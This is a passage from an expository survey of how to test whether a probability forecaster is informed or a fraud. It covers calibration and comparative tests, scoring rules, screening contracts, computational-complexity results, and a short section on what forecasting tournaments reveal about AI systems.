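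A whole theory for 100 days contains about 10³⁰ conditional forecasts, so the forecaster would have to deliver it as a formula or a program. Many honest experts could not do this. A meteorologist, for example, may know tomorrow's chance of rain only after she has seen this evening's satellite pictures. If that is all she claims to know, the tester cannot fairly demand a whole theory, and can use only tests that a fraud can pass.

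### Limiting what nature can do

The manager may instead rule out beforehand some of the processes that could generate the weather. Suppose he knows that the days are independent and that the chance of rain is either 30 percent every day or 70 percent every day. After 100 days, he passes a forecaster who announced 30 percent if fewer than 50 days were wet, and one who announced 70 percent if more than 50 were. He fails everyone else. An informed forecaster is almost certain to pass. An ignorant one has to guess between the two percentages, so no strategy guarantees him more than about an even chance of passing.

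Now suppose the manager must also allow for the possibility that a fair coin toss at the start chooses between the two processes. An expert in this case knows only that both are equally likely. If the test fails her at most 5 percent of the time, it can fail her theory at most 10 percent of the time under either process. The fraud can therefore announce her theory and pass with probability at least 90 percent, whichever process governs the weather.

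Whether a test can expose an ignorant forecaster therefore depends mainly on whether the permitted class of processes contains mixtures of its members. A class is convex if it contains every mixture of its members, and compact if, roughly, it also contains every limit of them. Olszewski and Sandroni show that if the permitted class is both, the ignorant forecaster can delay rejection for as long as he likes. Sandroni's argument about a rainmaker who draws lots still applies to such classes.

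Pomatto turned this observation into an exact condition. He measures the distance between two processes by the largest difference between the probabilities they give to the same event. The distance is 0 if the processes are identical and 1 if an endless record would be enough to tell them apart with certainty. A class is testable if, for every ε, some finite test satisfies both of Pomatto's demands. This is true if and only if, for every ε, some mixture of permitted processes (or of limits of them) is at least 1 − ε away from every permitted process. In the example with 30 and 70 percent, the even mixture is only about 1/2 away from each process, and the fraud can keep his chance of passing at one half.

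The corresponding test passes a forecaster if the record was more probable under her theory than under the mixture. If the weather came from the mixture, any permitted theory would probably fail. Since the mixture is an average of permitted processes, each strategy must also do badly under at least one of them. A fraud can beat an ordinary benchmark by announcing a copy of it with one record removed, but here that copy is not a permitted theory.

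The method gives concrete numbers if the manager knows that the days are independent and have the same chance of rain, but doesn't know that chance. He can mix the possible processes by treating every chance from 0 to 100 percent as equally likely. Each total from 0 to 100 wet days then has probability 1/101. A forecaster who announces 50 percent passes if between 40 and 60 days are wet. This happens about 96 percent of the time if she is right, but only 21 times in 101 under the mixture, and no other announcement covers more totals. No ignorant strategy can therefore guarantee a chance of passing above 21 percent. In a trial of 10,000 days, this limit falls to about 3 percent.

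Pomatto treats Markov processes, in which tomorrow's chances depend only on today's weather, in the same way. A forecaster has to do better than an observer who starts out ignorant of these chances and learns them from the record. Pomatto also proves that, for any sample size and any permitted rate of wrongly failing experts, the best test of this type makes a fraud's guaranteed chance of passing as low as any test can.

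#### Exchangeable weather

The good result for independent days no longer holds if the manager must also allow for mixtures of these processes. Together they form the *exchangeable* processes, under which the probability of a record depends on the number of wet days but not on their order. Bruno de Finetti proved that an exchangeable process behaves as if one chance of rain were drawn at random at the start and kept for ever. An expert on the process knows the odds of each possible draw.

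The class is convex and compact, so an ignorant forecaster can pass any finite test that the true forecast would pass. Roughly, this is because the draw happens only once, so even 100,000 days of weather give the tester just one observation of what the expert claims to know about.

Sandroni and Shmaya construct a test that works with an endless record and needs only daily forecasts. The tester can learn exactly which chance nature drew from the long-run share of wet days. He can also learn exactly what odds the forecaster assigned to the draw from her endless series of forecasts, because these odds determine how she revises her forecasts as the record grows. He then has one announced distribution and one number drawn from it, and he can apply a version of Olszewski and Sandroni's test to the pair. With finite data he can estimate the chance as precisely as he likes, but the fraud can still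 pass. The test therefore needs both the restriction on nature and the endless record.

#### Naming a date

In 2010, Nabil Al-Najjar, Sandroni, Rann Smorodinsky and Jonathan Weinstein published a test that allows a much wider class of processes and still gives a result in finite time. As Pomatto describes it, the forecaster has to name a date after which she will be able to make sharp predictions of future frequencies. The test allows any process that one can learn from data well enough to make such predictions. These processes include deterministic, independent and Markov processes.

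An ignorant forecaster has trouble choosing the date on which he must commit himself. Suppose that every day has a 50 percent chance of rain until day 5,000, when a coin toss sets the chance at either 10 or 90 percent from then on. The informed forecaster names a date a few months after day 5,000, when she can tell which it is. An ignorant forecaster who named day 1,000 has to commit himself before the record can help him. He could name a later date, but the class also contains processes in which the coin toss comes later still.

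This class is convex but testable. Sandroni and Shmaya note that the negative result does not apply to it because it is not compact. Pomatto also gives an example of a class that is neither convex nor testable, namely all processes in which the chance of rain on the first day is below 25 or above 75 percent. Anything is possible after the first day, so the restriction helps the tester very little.

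Knowing more about nature can even make testing harder, because a testable class of processes can contain a smaller class that isn't testable. If everybody knows that the weather is exchangeable, they also know that about 1,000 days are enough to estimate the chance of rain to within a few percentage points. The fraud can then name the same date as the expert and make the same prediction.

#### Ruling out as little as possible

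The manager may worry that a narrow class of theories will exclude the truth. Olszewski and Sandroni show that he can use a much milder restriction, which excludes only theories whose forecasts are close to 50 percent too often. To pass, the forecaster must have given the record a probability at least K times as high as coin tossing would, with K fixed beforehand. In a long enough trial, an expert who is right to depart from 50 percent reaches this threshold. If the weather really were a series of fair coin tosses, every permitted theory would probably fall short of it, so for each fraud there must be some record on which he is likely to fail. The class also contains the process that produces this record with certainty.

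Pomatto generalises the idea. The tester can choose any single process as a benchmark and permit every process that is far enough away from it, and no larger testable class contains all of these processes. But if the truth lies close to the benchmark, the tester dismisses an expert without testing the forecasts. In Olszewski and Sandroni's version, the tester dismisses an honest forecaster this way when the weather at the forecaster's airport is truly unpredictable.

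### Starting from the tester's own beliefs

Stewart (2009), in *Nonmanipulable Bayesian Testing*, drops the requirement that the test pass every expert. His tester has a prior, which assigns probabilities to the processes that might govern the weather. The test should pass an expert and fail a fraud with high probability, averaged over this prior. Stewart argues that only a tester who is extremely averse to uncertainty about the odds has a good reason to insist on passing every expert.

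Each evening, the tester works out his own forecast from the prior and the record so far. The forecaster passes if she meets two conditions over an endless record. From some day on, the probability her forecasts gave to the record so far must always exceed the probability his gave to it. The sum of the squared differences between her forecasts and his must also grow without limit. Without the second condition, a fraud could make bold forecasts until luck put him ahead, then keep his lead by copying the tester forever.

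If the weather comes from a process drawn according to the prior, a fraud fails this test with probability 1, even if he knows the prior. The tester's forecasts are then the best that anyone can make without further knowledge, and someone who keeps departing from them falls further and further behind. An expert passes unless the tester learns the true chances so quickly that the squared differences between the tester's forecasts and those chances add up to a finite number.

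Stewart works out the case of independent days with a constant chance of rain, where the tester treats every chance as equally likely. After w wet days out of n, the tester forecasts (w + 1)/(n + 2). His squared error shrinks roughly in proportion to 1/n. Since 1 + 1/2 + 1/3 + … grows without limit, the sum of his squared errors does too, and the expert passes. But the sum grows extremely slowly. If the true chance is 50 percent, its expected value is only about 0.7 after 100 days and about 3 after a million days, so a tester with a real record could hardly tell that it would keep growing without limit.

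The test fails an expert who knows the true probabilities when the tester quickly learns them himself. If his prior gives equal weight to a 30 percent chance every day and a 70 percent chance every day, he will know which is right within weeks, his forecasts will match the expert's, and she will fail. No other test would do much better with this prior, because a fraud who picks one of the two at random is right half the time. Stewart thinks these rejections do little harm, since the expert had little left to teach the tester. This is reasonable if the tester only wants good forecasts, but a manager who wants to know whether the candidate is competent would get the wrong answer.

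Stewart also shows that, whatever the prior, the processes on which an expert may fail form a topologically small set. This is weak reassurance because, as he notes, every prior puts all its probability on some topologically small set. Such a set can therefore contain every process that the tester believes possible.

### What the tester has to know beforehand

A manager can expose an ignorant forecaster without knowing anything about the weather if he asks her for a complete theory and sets no end date for the test. This requires a forecaster who can commit to a complete theory, and it means the manager can never declare that she has passed for good.

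If the manager assumes that nature follows one of a limited set of processes, he can often reach a verdict in finite time, but he must know that the assumption is true. Olszewski and Sandroni consider it very difficult to show that an important economic variable follows, say, a Markov process, and note that data can at best refute such an assumption. A narrow restriction also makes the forecaster less useful. If the manager already knows that the chance of rain is the same every day and the days are independent, he can estimate that chance from the record without paying an expert, who could only have told him sooner.

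If the tester allows a wider class of possible processes, an expert can teach him more, but the test is less likely to deter a fraud. Pomatto observes that the argument for deterrence assumes frauds fear the worst process in the class, which is a stronger assumption when the class is larger.

Stewart's test requires the manager to assign probabilities to the possible processes, and the protection against frauds holds only under those probabilities. If he assigns zero probability to the process that governs the airport's weather, a fraud may pass.

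## Does it help to compare forecasters or make them bet?

So far the manager has tested one forecaster at a time. If he has two candidates and one is informed, he can identify that one within a fixed number of days, even if he knows nothing about the weather. If neither is informed, both may pass. Making candidates bet on their forecasts can deter some uninformed ones, but not all.

### Scoring rules

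The Brier score charges (p − x)² for a forecast p, where x is 1 if it rains and 0 if it stays dry, so a lower score is better. If the true chance of rain is q, the expected charge is

q(1 − p)² + (1 − q)p² = q(1 − q) + (p − q)².

The forecaster can influence only the last term, which is zero if she announces q. A scoring rule is *proper* if, as here, a forecaster gets her best expected score by announcing what she believes. A penalty equal to the plain distance between p and x is not proper, because a forecaster who believes the chance is 30 percent expects a penalty of 0.42 if she announces 30 percent and only 0.30 if she announces 0 percent.

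The log score is also proper. It is minus the natural logarithm of the probability that the forecaster gave to what happened, so a 50 percent forecast of rain always scores 0.69, and a 0 percent forecast scores infinity if it rains. Adding the daily scores is equivalent to multiplying the daily probabilities, so the forecaster with the lowest total gave the whole record the highest probability.

Foster and Hart recommend the Brier score over the calibration score for identifying expertise. The average Brier score is the sum of the calibration score and a refinement score, which is low if the forecaster sorts wet and dry days into different groups. In the earlier example of alternating weather, Anna's 50 percent forecasts give her a Brier score of 0.25, all of it from refinement. Carla's forecasts of 10 and 90 percent give her a score of 0.01, all of it from calibration.

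But a Brier score cannot establish a single forecaster's competence, because the manager doesn't know the term q(1 − q), which is part of even an informed forecaster's expected score. At the airport where the chance is 55 percent on some days and 5 percent on others, the almanac clerk, who says 30 percent every evening, can expect a score of 0.21, and an informed forecaster about 0.15. If the chance were 30 percent every day, however, the informed forecaster would also expect 0.21. A manager who sees a score of 0.21 can't tell whether the forecaster is poor or the weather is unpredictable.

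The tester could set a pass mark. If every day is a fair coin toss, an informed forecaster says 50 percent and scores exactly 0.25, so the mark can't be stricter than 0.25 without being unfair to her. But anyone who says 50 percent every day also scores 0.25, whatever the weather, and therefore passes.

The difficulty disappears if the manager only wants to rank two forecasters who worked on the same days. The q(1 − q) term is the same for both, so the difference between their expected scores depends only on how far each was from the true chances. At the airport with 55 and 5 percent days, the informed forecaster has a more than 99 percent chance of being ahead of the clerk after 100 days. If one had worked in April and the other in July, the comparison would be much less informative, because one month may be harder to forecast than the other.

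The person with the knowledge does not always get the better score either. Foster and Hart describe an easy method, called "calibeating", for beating any forecaster whose forecasts one can hear first. Suppose a copyist listens to Carla's forecast each evening, then announces the percentage of past days that were wet when she gave the same forecast. He soon says 0 percent whenever she says 10, and 100 whenever she says 90. In the long run, his Brier score is lower than hers by the amount of her calibration score, although everything he knows about tomorrow comes from her.

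### When one of them is informed

*Comparative Testing of Experts* (Al-Najjar and Weinstein, 2008) shows that a simple comparison can identify the informed forecaster in a fixed finite time. The manager multiplies the probabilities that each forecaster gave to the actual daily outcomes and picks the forecaster with the larger product, which is the same as ranking them by log score. He needs no prior knowledge of the weather, and he doesn't have to ask what either forecaster would have predicted if the weather had been different.

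This works because the ratio of the ignorant forecaster's product to the informed one's tends to shrink when his forecasts are wrong. On a day when the true chance of rain is q and he says p, rain multiplies the ratio by p/q and a dry day multiplies it by (1 − p)/(1 − q). The expected factor is p + (1 − p) = 1, so he cannot expect to gain on her. The expected square root of the factor is at most √(1 − (p − q)²), which is below 1 whenever p differs from q. If he is 20 points off, it is at most 0.98, and the product of these bounds over 150 such days is below 0.05. The chance that he is at least 20 points off on 150 days or more and still finishes ahead is therefore below 5 percent, however long the trial lasts and however he randomises. Al-Najjar and Weinstein derive their own bound from a 1992 result by Drew Fudenberg and David Levine on how fast such ratios converge.

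An ignorant forecaster can still do well if his forecasts are close to the truth on nearly every day. He might manage this by luck, or because the weather is easy to learn from the record.

Sandroni's theorem doesn't apply here because the rainmaker now gains by choosing a process at random. Suppose again that a coin toss permanently sets the chance of rain at either 30 or 70 percent. An ignorant forecaster tested alone can pass by using the even mixture of the two processes, but a rival who knows the result of the toss will give the actual record nearly twice the probability that the mixture gives it. The rival will almost certainly be ahead after 100 days. Al-Najjar and Weinstein likewise explain the reversal by noting that, with an informed rival, a random choice among processes is no longer equivalent to a single process.

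Comparing forecasters can favour the less informed one. Suppose two forecasters disagree only on the first day, when the informed one gives rain a 60 percent chance and the ignorant one gives it 40. If it stays dry, the ignorant one wins, and no later day can correct the mistake. Kavaler and Smorodinsky (2017) show in *On comparison of expert* that a test that never ranks an ignorant forecaster above an informed one must sometimes return no verdict, as it would have to here. Their test uses the long-run behaviour of the likelihood ratio, and it is sure to identify the informed forecaster whenever an endless record would distinguish the two theories with certainty.

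#### Cross-calibration

*Testing Multiple Forecasters* (Feinberg and Stewart, 2008) extends the calibration test to several forecasters. The manager groups the days by the combination of forecasts he received. One group, for example, might contain all the days for which one forecaster said 40 percent and the other said 30. The share of wet days in this group cannot be both 40 and 30 percent, so if the combination keeps recurring, at least one forecaster must fail the test.

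In the formal version, each forecaster chooses one of n equal intervals between 0 and 100 percent, with n greater than 4, and they all announce their choices at the same time each day. A forecaster passes if, for every combination of choices that occurs infinitely often, the share of wet days among the days with that combination settles within the interval he announced.

The clerk passes an ordinary calibration test at the airport where the chance of rain is 55 percent on some days and 5 percent on others. In a cross-calibration test against an informed forecaster, the manager looks separately at the evenings on which the forecaster said 55 percent and the clerk said 30. It rains after 55 percent of these evenings, so the clerk fails. The forecaster's predictions identify days on which his are wrong, and he cannot guard against this without knowing what she knows.

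Feinberg and Stewart prove that an informed forecaster passes with probability 1, whatever the others do. If she is present, any given strategy of an ignorant forecaster is certain to fail under all but a topologically small set of processes, because two forecasters can both pass only if, from some day on, they always announce the same interval or neighbouring ones. The ignorant forecaster will very probably fail in finite time, but the number of days this takes may have no upper limit that holds for all his strategies. Al-Najjar and Weinstein's result is stronger in this respect, but they show only that each ignorant strategy is likely to lose under some process, while Feinberg and Stewart show that it fails under most processes in the topological sense.

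### When nobody is informed

Comparing two ignorant forecasters still produces a ranking, and the manager may mistake the winner for an expert. Olszewski and Sandroni proved in *Manipulability of comparative tests* (2009) that a more elaborate comparison doesn't solve this problem. In their setting, several self-proclaimed experts announce their probabilities before any data arrive. The test may use all the announcements to judge each one, but it must rarely reject the true probabilities. Even if none of the experts knows anything, each can choose forecasts at random, independently of the others, so that all of them are likely to pass whatever the data turn out to be.

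This is easiest to see for a trial of fixed length. Suppose Frank knows how the other ignorant forecasters will randomise. For him, the comparison is then an ordinary randomised test that a forecaster who knew the truth would pass, and Sandroni's theorem gives him a strategy for passing it. The same is true of each of the others. A fixed-point argument of the kind John Nash used for equilibria in games then shows that there is a set of strategies in which each is a good reply to the rest.

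The positive results and this negative one differ mainly in whether at least one of the forecasters is informed. The manager can use the comparison to find out which forecaster is informed if he already knows that one is, but not to find out whether any of them is. Feinberg and Stewart remark that Al-Najjar and Weinstein's test has no power against forecasters who are all acting strategically to pass it.

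Feinberg and Stewart partly address this case with a stricter version of cross-calibration, in which the intervals no longer share end points. Whatever strategies the ignorant forecasters choose, the chance that two or more of them pass together is zero, except on a topologically small set of weather records. But the strict test also fails some informed forecasters. Suppose the true chance of rain is always slightly below 10 percent but approaches it quickly. An informed forecaster rightly announces the interval below 10 percent, but the share of wet days converges to exactly 10 percent, which belongs to the next interval. The strict test therefore breaks the condition that Olszewski and Sandroni impose.

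Even the strict test may pass one ignorant forecaster. It also relies on the forecasters being unable to coordinate their random choices. If they can, they may all announce the same forecasts and pass together as easily as one could alone.

### Making forecasters bet

The manager could instead offer a contract whose payments depend on the forecast and the weather, to attract only informed forecasters, but uninformed ones may sign it too. Suppose he pays $100 a day minus $400 times the day's Brier score. If each day's weather is a fair coin toss, an informed forecaster says 50 percent and earns nothing, so she would refuse a contract that paid any less. But someone who knows nothing can also say 50 percent every day and be sure of breaking even at any airport.

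In *Testing Experts Who Can Learn*, Whitmeyer and Zhang (2026) show that every such contract fails in this way if expertise is fixed knowledge, restating a result that Olszewski and Sandroni published in 2007. Whitmeyer and Zhang assume that a forecaster who refuses the contract gets zero and that one who accepts wants the highest expected payment. An expert may be unsure which of several models of the weather is right. Her beliefs about the models determine the probability she gives to rain, and therefore how much she can expect from the contract. An ignorant person with the same beliefs expects the same amount, so if experts accept the contract whatever their beliefs, he does too. By the minimax theorem, he can even randomise his reports so that his expected payment is at least zero whichever model is true.

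Whitmeyer and Zhang define expertise differently, as the ability to acquire information and improve one's beliefs. An expert who signs the contract can run a study before she reports, while a charlatan cannot. Whitmeyer and Zhang cite evidence from geopolitical forecasting tournaments, where people who revised their forecasts more often also looked up more information and became more accurate over time. How often people revised was unrelated to the accuracy of their first forecasts.

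#### A worked example

Whitmeyer and Zhang's example has two models. Applied to the airport, one gives a 3/4 chance of rain on the day a new runway opens, and the other gives a 3/4 chance that it stays dry. A pilot study points to the correct model 3/4 of the time. Under the contract, the forecaster receives a payment, names the outcome he considers less likely, and pays a penalty if it happens. Suppose the payment is $7,600, the penalty is $16,000 and the study costs $1,000.

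A charlatan who thinks both models equally likely gives rain a chance of 1/2. Whichever outcome he names, his expected penalty is 8, so the contract is worth 7.6 − 8 = −0.4 to him and he refuses it.

An expert with the same belief carries out the study and names the outcome that is less likely under the model the study indicates. If the study is right, which has probability 3/4, she pays the penalty with probability 1/4. If it is wrong, she pays with probability 3/4. Her total chance of paying is 3/16 + 3/16 = 3/8, and the contract is worth 7.6 − 6 − 1 = +0.6 to her. She accepts, although before the study she knew no more than he did.

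Every expert will sign at these prices. An expert who already leans strongly towards one model can skip the study, and any other expert can earn 0.6 by doing the study, because the chance of 3/8 is the same under both models. A charlatan refuses only if he gives the rainy model a probability between 45 and 55 percent. If he gives it 80 percent for no good reason, he puts the chance of a dry day at 35 percent, expects to earn 7.6 − 5.6 = 2, and signs.

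#### The general result and its limits

Whitmeyer and Zhang's theorem covers any finite number of outcomes. Let α be the highest probability that a person's belief about the models can give to the outcome that person considers least likely. In the example, α is 1/2. Experts close to this level of uncertainty are the hardest to attract. The theorem assumes that each of them, unless she is already certain of a model, can do a study that costs at most K and lowers her chance of paying the penalty by at least a fixed amount ε. The manager then sets the penalty above K/ε, so that the study is worth its cost, and sets the payment slightly below α times the penalty. All these experts accept, and there is at least one belief about the models for which charlatans who hold it refuse.

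A contract that deterred charlatans whatever they believed would also deter experts. A charlatan might hold any belief that an expert can hold, before or after her study. If charlatans expected to lose money under all of these beliefs, an expert would expect to lose money whatever her study showed, on top of what she paid for the study. The contract therefore deters charlatans who realise how uncertain they are, but not overconfident ones.

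The manager also needs to know roughly what the study costs and how much it helps. With the prices above, an expert who is evenly divided between the models would refuse if the study cost more than 1.6. If the manager cannot put an upper limit on the cost, no single contract is sure to work. The expert must be willing to risk a large penalty for a small expected gain. Finally, the assumption excludes some kinds of weather. For example, if one possible model is a fair coin toss, an expert who is nearly certain of that model has almost nothing to gain from any study.

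A contract can still separate an expert from a charlatan who can learn a little, as long as the expert can learn enough more. Suppose the charlatan has a free study that is right 60 percent of the time. At even odds, his chance of paying the penalty falls to 45 percent, and the contract is worth +0.4 to him. If the manager lowers the payment to 7.1, the contract is worth −0.1 to the charlatan and still +0.1 to the expert.

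#### Protecting the decision instead

The manager may not need to know who is informed if he mainly wants to avoid bad decisions. In *The principal-agent approach to testing experts*, Olszewski and Peski study contracts tied to the results of the manager's decisions. The manager compares what he earns by following the forecasts with what his usual routine would have earned. The expert chooses a grace period during which the manager can't dismiss him. After that, the expert has to leave for good once the manager's average earnings, including the expert's pay, fall below what the routine would have earned. While he stays, the expert receives compensation for his time and a small bonus proportional to the manager's earnings.

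If the manager cares only about his long-run average earnings, such contracts give him almost as much as he could get from an honest, informed expert when the expert is informed, and cost him almost nothing when the expert is ignorant. He may never learn which kind he hired. If he discounts future earnings at a fixed rate, he cannot have both guarantees in full. A sufficiently patient manager can come close, but only if he can rehire an expert after a period without forecasts.

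### What a forecasting tournament can show about an AI system

In a forecasting tournament, many people or programs answer the same questions about future events, and the organisers score them once the answers are known. *Forecasting Tournaments* (2014) recommends such contests for political disputes, because a side that keeps losing comes under growing pressure to admit its mistakes. ForecastBench, a benchmark run by the Forecasting Research Institute, and the forecasting site Metaculus use tournaments to compare AI systems with people. One common objection to AI tests is that the system may have memorised the answers, which is impossible when the events haven't happened yet.

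If an AI system beats a group of skilled people on the same questions by more than chance would explain, its forecasts were closer to the true probabilities than theirs, as measured by the scoring rule, but may still have been far off. Suppose half of the events have a 90 percent chance of happening and the rest have a 10 percent chance. People who say 50 percent every time will score 0.25, and a system that says 60 percent for the likely events and 40 percent for the unlikely ones can expect 0.18. The system will win easily, but a forecaster who knew the true probabilities would expect 0.09.

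A large number of questions can also make the evidence look stronger than it is. Five hundred questions about share prices in the same month may all depend on whether the market crashes, and if it does, a system that happened to be pessimistic will do well on most of them. If a hundred equally good systems enter, one will come first by luck, so its lead is weaker evidence than the same lead in a contest between two.

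A high rank may also reflect other people's knowledge. A system that can read a betting market's prices before it answers is like Carla's copyist, and it may beat the market by correcting the market's habitual errors. Such a system is useful as long as there is a market to read, but its rank is poor evidence of how it would do on questions nobody else has forecast.

Checking whether several AI systems agree doesn't help much either. Comparative tests depend on disagreement with an informed rival. Systems trained on much the same text may share the same mistakes, in which case their forecasts will agree whether or not any of them is informed.

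Someone who only wants to use the forecasts can worry less about this. Olszewski and Peski cite James Hannan's 1957 theorem that a decision maker with a finite number of sources can do about as well in the long run as if he had always followed the best one, even without knowing in advance which one that is. If all the sources are poor, he is only guaranteed to do about as well as the best of them.

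## What changes when computing power is limited?

Sandroni's theorem guarantees that an ignorant forecaster has a strategy for passing, but it doesn't limit how much computation is needed to find one. A computer that examined a billion weather records a second would need about 40 trillion years to check every possible record of a 100-day trial. In a calibration test, the forecaster can avoid this search by keeping a running record of his surpluses. Other tests might have no such shortcut, in which case the manager could safely ignore the theorem.

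### Measuring the work

Computer scientists measure the work a method does by how fast its number of steps grows with the input length n. A method runs in polynomial time if the number of steps never exceeds some fixed power of n, such as n³. When n is 100, n³ is a million and 2ⁿ is about 10³⁰. Doubling n multiplies n³ by 8 and squares 2ⁿ. Researchers usually use "polynomial time" to mean "efficient", although a method that took n⁵⁰ steps would be too slow to use.

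PSPACE is the class of yes-or-no problems that a computer can solve with a polynomial amount of memory, however long it takes. One example is whether the player to move can force a win from a given position in Hex, a board game, when the board can be any size. The computer can play through the continuations one at a time, reusing the same memory, but on large boards there are far too many to finish. Nobody has proved that problems like this one have no polynomial-time solution, though most researchers believe it. The hardness results below depend on similar unproven assumptions.

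### A test slightly more complex than the forecasters

In *The Complexity of Forecast Testing* (2006), Vohra and the computer scientist Lance Fortnow prove three results about tests that have an end date and use only the daily forecasts.

For the first, suppose the manager has a copy of the program that a candidate uses, and the program makes no random draws. He runs it and writes down a five-day weather record in which each day has the outcome that the program gave the lower probability. The program therefore gives the whole record a probability of at most 1/32. The manager puts the record in the sealed envelope described earlier, and fails a forecaster only if the record occurs and she gave it a probability below 5 percent. An informed forecaster is as safe as before, but the program is certain to fail if the record occurs.

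A single record can expose every program on a list if the programs take turns in the order 1, 1, 2, 1, 2, 3, 1, 2, 3, 4 and so on. Each day's weather is an outcome that the program whose turn it is gave at most a 50 percent chance. After a program's fifth turn, the probability it has given to the whole record is below 5 percent. The first program has its fifth turn on day 11 and the hundredth on day 5,456. The list can contain every program that keeps within a given time limit. Fortnow and Vohra outline how to extend the argument to programs that randomise.

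The manager has to run the programs himself, so his test takes longer than any one of them by a factor polynomial in n. Fortnow and Vohra call this result unsurprising. The test is also of little use against a fraud who has a more powerful computer than the manager. Fortnow and Vohra's other two tests require very little computation from the manager but, under widely held assumptions, an impossible amount from the fraud.

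### The factoring test

The second test treats the weather as a binary message, with 1 for a wet day and 0 for a dry one. Fortnow and Vohra's version handles numbers of any size with any number of prime factors. A fifteen-day version, limited to products of two different small primes, works the same way.

Say the first week is wet, dry, wet, wet, dry, wet, wet. That spells 1011011, which is 91. The next eight days spell 1101 and 0111, which are 13 and 7. Since 13 × 7 = 91, the weather has announced a number and then its prime factors. After day 15, the manager does the following:

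1. Read the first seven days as a number m, and the next eight as two numbers a and b.
2. Check whether a and b are primes, a is larger than b, and a × b = m. If not, pass the forecaster.
3. Otherwise, multiply together the probabilities she gave to the actual weather on the last eight days. Pass her if the product is at least ε, and fail her if it is smaller.

The manager never has to factor anything. He only multiplies and checks for primes, and there are fast methods for both.

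To see that the test passes the truth, let P(m) be the true probability that the first week spells m, and Q(m) the true probability that the correct factors follow if it does. An informed forecaster's product in step 3 is exactly Q(m). She can therefore fail only on numbers for which Q(m) is below ε, and her total chance of failing is

Σ P(m) · Q(m) ≤ ε · Σ P(m) ≤ ε,

where the sums run over those numbers. The rule that a must be larger than b matters here, because it leaves only one correct answer for each m. If the manager also accepted "7, 13", he could fail her on either order, and her chance of failing could reach 2ε.

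If an ignorant forecaster passes with probability at least 95 percent on every record, with ε = 0.05, anyone with a copy of his program could use it to factor 91. They would enter the first week's weather, ask for the chance of rain on day 8, draw rain or no rain with that chance, and enter the result as though it had happened. They would then repeat this for each day through day 15. To pass on the true record, the program must give the last eight days a probability of at least 5 percent in at least 95 percent of its runs. The invented weather therefore encodes 13 and 7 with a probability of at least 0.95 × 0.05, or 4.75 percent. Each attempt can be checked quickly by multiplying the two encoded numbers, and the chance that a hundred attempts all fail is below 1 percent.

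This is a needlessly complicated way to factor 91, but the same argument applies to a product of two primes of 1,024 binary digits each, which requires a trial of 4,096 days, or about 11 years. No published method can factor such numbers in a reasonable time on an ordinary computer, and much of the world's encryption depends on this difficulty. A fast forecasting program that passed the factoring test on every record would break that encryption.

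### The PSPACE test

Fortnow and Vohra's third test replaces the factors with an interactive proof, a conversation in which a *prover* with unlimited computing power tries to convince a *verifier* with limited power that a claim is true. A prover who follows the rules succeeds if the claim is true (completeness), and no prover has more than a small chance of succeeding if it is false, even by cheating (soundness).

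For example, a woman might want to convince a colour-blind man that two balls have different colours. He holds them behind his back, tosses a coin to decide whether to swap them, shows them again and asks her whether he did. If the balls are the same colour, her chance of being right 20 times in a row is about one in a million.

Adi Shamir, building on work by Fortnow and others, showed that every PSPACE problem has an interactive proof. In his version, the prover sends formulas, and the verifier replies to each with a random number from a huge range. Nearly all these numbers are "good". If every reply is good, at most one series of messages from the prover will convince the verifier.

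In the PSPACE test, the weather encodes a question of length n, such as a Hex position, followed by a complete conversation about it. The forecaster fails if she gave each of the verifier's numbers a probability of at most 1/√q, she gave the prover's messages a combined probability of at most 1/n, and the conversation would have convinced the verifier.

An informed forecaster rarely fails, for much the same reason as in the factoring test. There is normally only one convincing series of messages, and if the true probability of that series is below 1/n, it seldom occurs. The condition on the verifier's numbers protects the forecaster against processes that steer towards the few bad numbers.

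An ignorant forecaster who passes could stand in for the prover, by drawing each of the prover's messages from his forecasts. If the claim is true, he convinces a real verifier in roughly one conversation out of n. If it is false, he practically never does. Repeating the conversation often enough therefore settles the question, so his program can solve any problem in PSPACE. The manager's own work grows only in proportion to the length of the record. (A large quantum computer could factor quickly, by a method that Peter Shor published in 1994, but researchers do not expect one to solve the hardest PSPACE problems.)

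Chang and Lyuu (2007) find in *Efficient Testing of Forecasts* that the fraud needs even more computing power if he must pick one deterministic program at random before the trial and use it throughout.

### How much these tests expose

Fortnow and Vohra conclude that Sandroni's theorem has little relevance to testing practical forecasting algorithms. Their proofs support a narrower claim, stated in the abstract of the published version, that an efficient forecaster cannot always fool their test independently of nature (Fortnow and Vohra, 2009).

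In the fifteen-day factoring test, only 14 of the 32,768 possible weather records encode a number followed by its two prime factors. On all the others, the manager passes everybody, including the clerk who copies 30 percent from an almanac. In the 4,096-day version, fewer than 1 in 10⁶⁰⁰ records can lead the manager to fail anyone. An examiner who writes his own questions can make sure that such a number comes up, but an airport can't choose its weather.

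A simple process can expose the fraud. Fortnow and Vohra suggest one that picks two large primes at random, then outputs their product followed by the primes. A forecaster who passes the test under this process can factor such products on average, which would be enough to break many encryption systems.

This example also shows how demanding the test is for an expert. Suppose a forecaster knows exactly how nature picks the primes but not which ones it has picked. Most people would say she understands the process, but she cannot work out tomorrow's chance of rain without factoring the product, so she fails too. The proof applies only to a forecaster who can announce the true conditional probabilities, however she gets them.

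By contrast, people do use calibration tests, and *Expressible inspections* (Hu and Shmaya, 2013) reports that researchers have found a polynomial-time method of passing each one without knowledge. The paper gives an example of a test that needs only two running counts. A forecaster gets a penalty point whenever he leans the wrong way, by giving rain less than 50 percent on a wet day or at least 50 percent on a dry one, and a credit otherwise. He fails if, after a long initial period, his penalties exceed his credits by more than a fixed share of the days.

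The ignorant forecaster says either 25 or 75 percent every evening. He chooses at random as in Foster and Hart's procedure, but replaces each forecast's surplus with its excess of penalties over credits. If the trial is long enough, he is almost certain to pass the test on every record.

Calibration gets harder when there are many kinds of weather and the manager wants high precision. *(weak) Calibration is Computationally Hard* (Hazan and Kakade, 2012) considers a smoothed kind of calibration. It shows that a method whose total running time was polynomial in both the number of outcomes and the precision would also give a fast way to find approximate Nash equilibria in games. Finding an equilibrium is the best-known problem in a class called PPAD, which *A Survey of PPAD-Completeness for Computing Nash Equilibria* (Goldberg, 2011) describes as problems that always have a solution because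 of a specific combinatorial principle. As with factoring, most researchers doubt that a fast method exists. This difficulty doesn't stop a fraud who only has to give the chance of rain to the nearest 5 percentage points.

### When the forecaster must use a program

Hu and Shmaya require only that the fraud use a computer program, with no limit on its time or memory. Their trials have no end date. The manager hears only the daily forecasts and may dismiss the forecaster on any day. Olszewski and Sandroni had shown that an ignorant forecaster can manipulate every test of this kind that passes the truth. Hu and Shmaya also require the manager's test to be *expressible*, which means that a program can decide, from the forecasts and the weather up to any given day, whether the forecaster has failed by then. They regard a test as a contract, so there must be a definite procedure for deciding whether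 the forecaster has broken it.

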